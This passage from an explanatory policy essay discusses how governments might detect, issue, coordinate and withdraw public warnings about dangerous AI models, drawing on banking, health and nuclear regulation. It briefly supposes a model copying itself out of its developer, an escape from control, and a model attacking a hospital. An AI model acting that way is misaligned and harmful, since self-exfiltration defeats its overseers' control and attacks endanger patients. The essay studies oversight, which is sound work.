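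Governments can prepare in the meantime without agreeing on a probability. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining a wide range of crises and asking who would detect each one, which agency would be responsible for it and what legal powers that agency would need. In their pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. The evidence is thin, because the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities. Still, a government that did this exercise would learn whether anyone was responsible for warning the public.

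### Secrecy against public notice

Officials have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, but they tend to withhold everything else too. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on it in September. The public could not tell whether the tests were strict or what result would lead to a warning.

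One compromise is to allow temporary delays. After alerting defenders privately, a coordinator would have two weeks to publish a short notice. An official who wanted more time would have to sign an extension with a fixed end date, and the council would see the reasons. Critics could fairly object that criminals can learn where to look from even a vague notice, which matters most when the danger is a biological weapon.

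### National or international authority

An AI model in a Californian data centre can attack a hospital in Kenya, whose government has no right to see the developer's reports. Mehta would model the system on international banking regulation, in which a committee in Basel agrees on standards and national supervisors apply them. The United States, the European Union, Britain and others would each have their own coordinator, use the same reporting form and recognise each other's work. Mehta thinks agreement between the United States, the EU and just one other major jurisdiction would help a great deal. This network would not need a world regulator, but its members would have to trust each other to report honestly.

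Mengesha looks to health and nuclear safety, where governments have accepted stronger duties. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of deciding that it may be an international emergency. WHO can also use unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them, even if the country has reported nothing. But international bodies can be slow too. In January 2020, WHO's advisers were divided over the new coronavirus, and WHO did not declare an emergency until a week later.

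The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear accidents provides a common vocabulary, although Japan took a month to raise Fukushima to the top level. AI incidents would be harder to classify. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself, which could be a near miss or the start of something worse.

### When the government denies the danger

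President Trump has called talk of AI risks to humanity a hoax. If one agency had a monopoly on public warnings, a president who believed this could stop them all by instructing that agency. A clearing house would still pass reports to companies, but the coordinator works for the same government.

Mehta also worries about the opposite abuse, in which officials use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those out of favour. The proposed safeguards include court review, limits on how officials may use the data, and an expiry date by which the legislature must renew the system. But the expiry date would also let a government that thought the danger was imaginary end the system by doing nothing.

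A rule that Mehta borrows from banking might work better against denial. The coordinator would keep the final decision but would have to respond publicly, with reasons, to a published index. A government could still reject a council's warning, sometimes rightly, but critics could examine its reasons.

Other governments provide a further safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute has published more about the dangers of some American models than American agencies have. US states can also investigate and speak publicly, which is partly why ARI wants Congress to preserve their powers. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws. Supporters of a single national law can object that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, but Congress could standardise what companies must do and still leave states free to publish what they find.

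### Who may withdraw a warning?

Only those who made an estimate should be able to withdraw it. Ministers should be able to lift their own orders and change their own advice, but not announce that a council's probability estimate has fallen. Otherwise a politician could cancel an inconvenient warning without new evidence. A company should be able to submit evidence that it has fixed a model, but not decide whether that evidence is good enough. Under open publication, nobody can withdraw anyone else's warning, so if the official body disagreed with one, it would have to state its disagreement alongside the warning.

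A clearing house has to send a withdrawal to everyone who received the original report, or some companies will keep acting on that report. Mehta wants safeguards to relax when AI progress slows, partly because rules that only tighten may lose political support. This makes sense for restrictions on a company's own models, but less sense for a warning about a model that anyone can download, because the danger remains after progress slows. Before withdrawing that warning, the issuer would need evidence that defences had improved.

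Estimates that hover near a threshold cause a smaller problem. If a council issued a warning whenever its estimate rose above 1% and withdrew it whenever the estimate fell back below, an estimate drifting between 0.9% and 1.1% could lead to a new announcement every week. The council could avoid this by issuing the warning at 1% and withdrawing it only below 0.5%, as long as it published both figures in advance.
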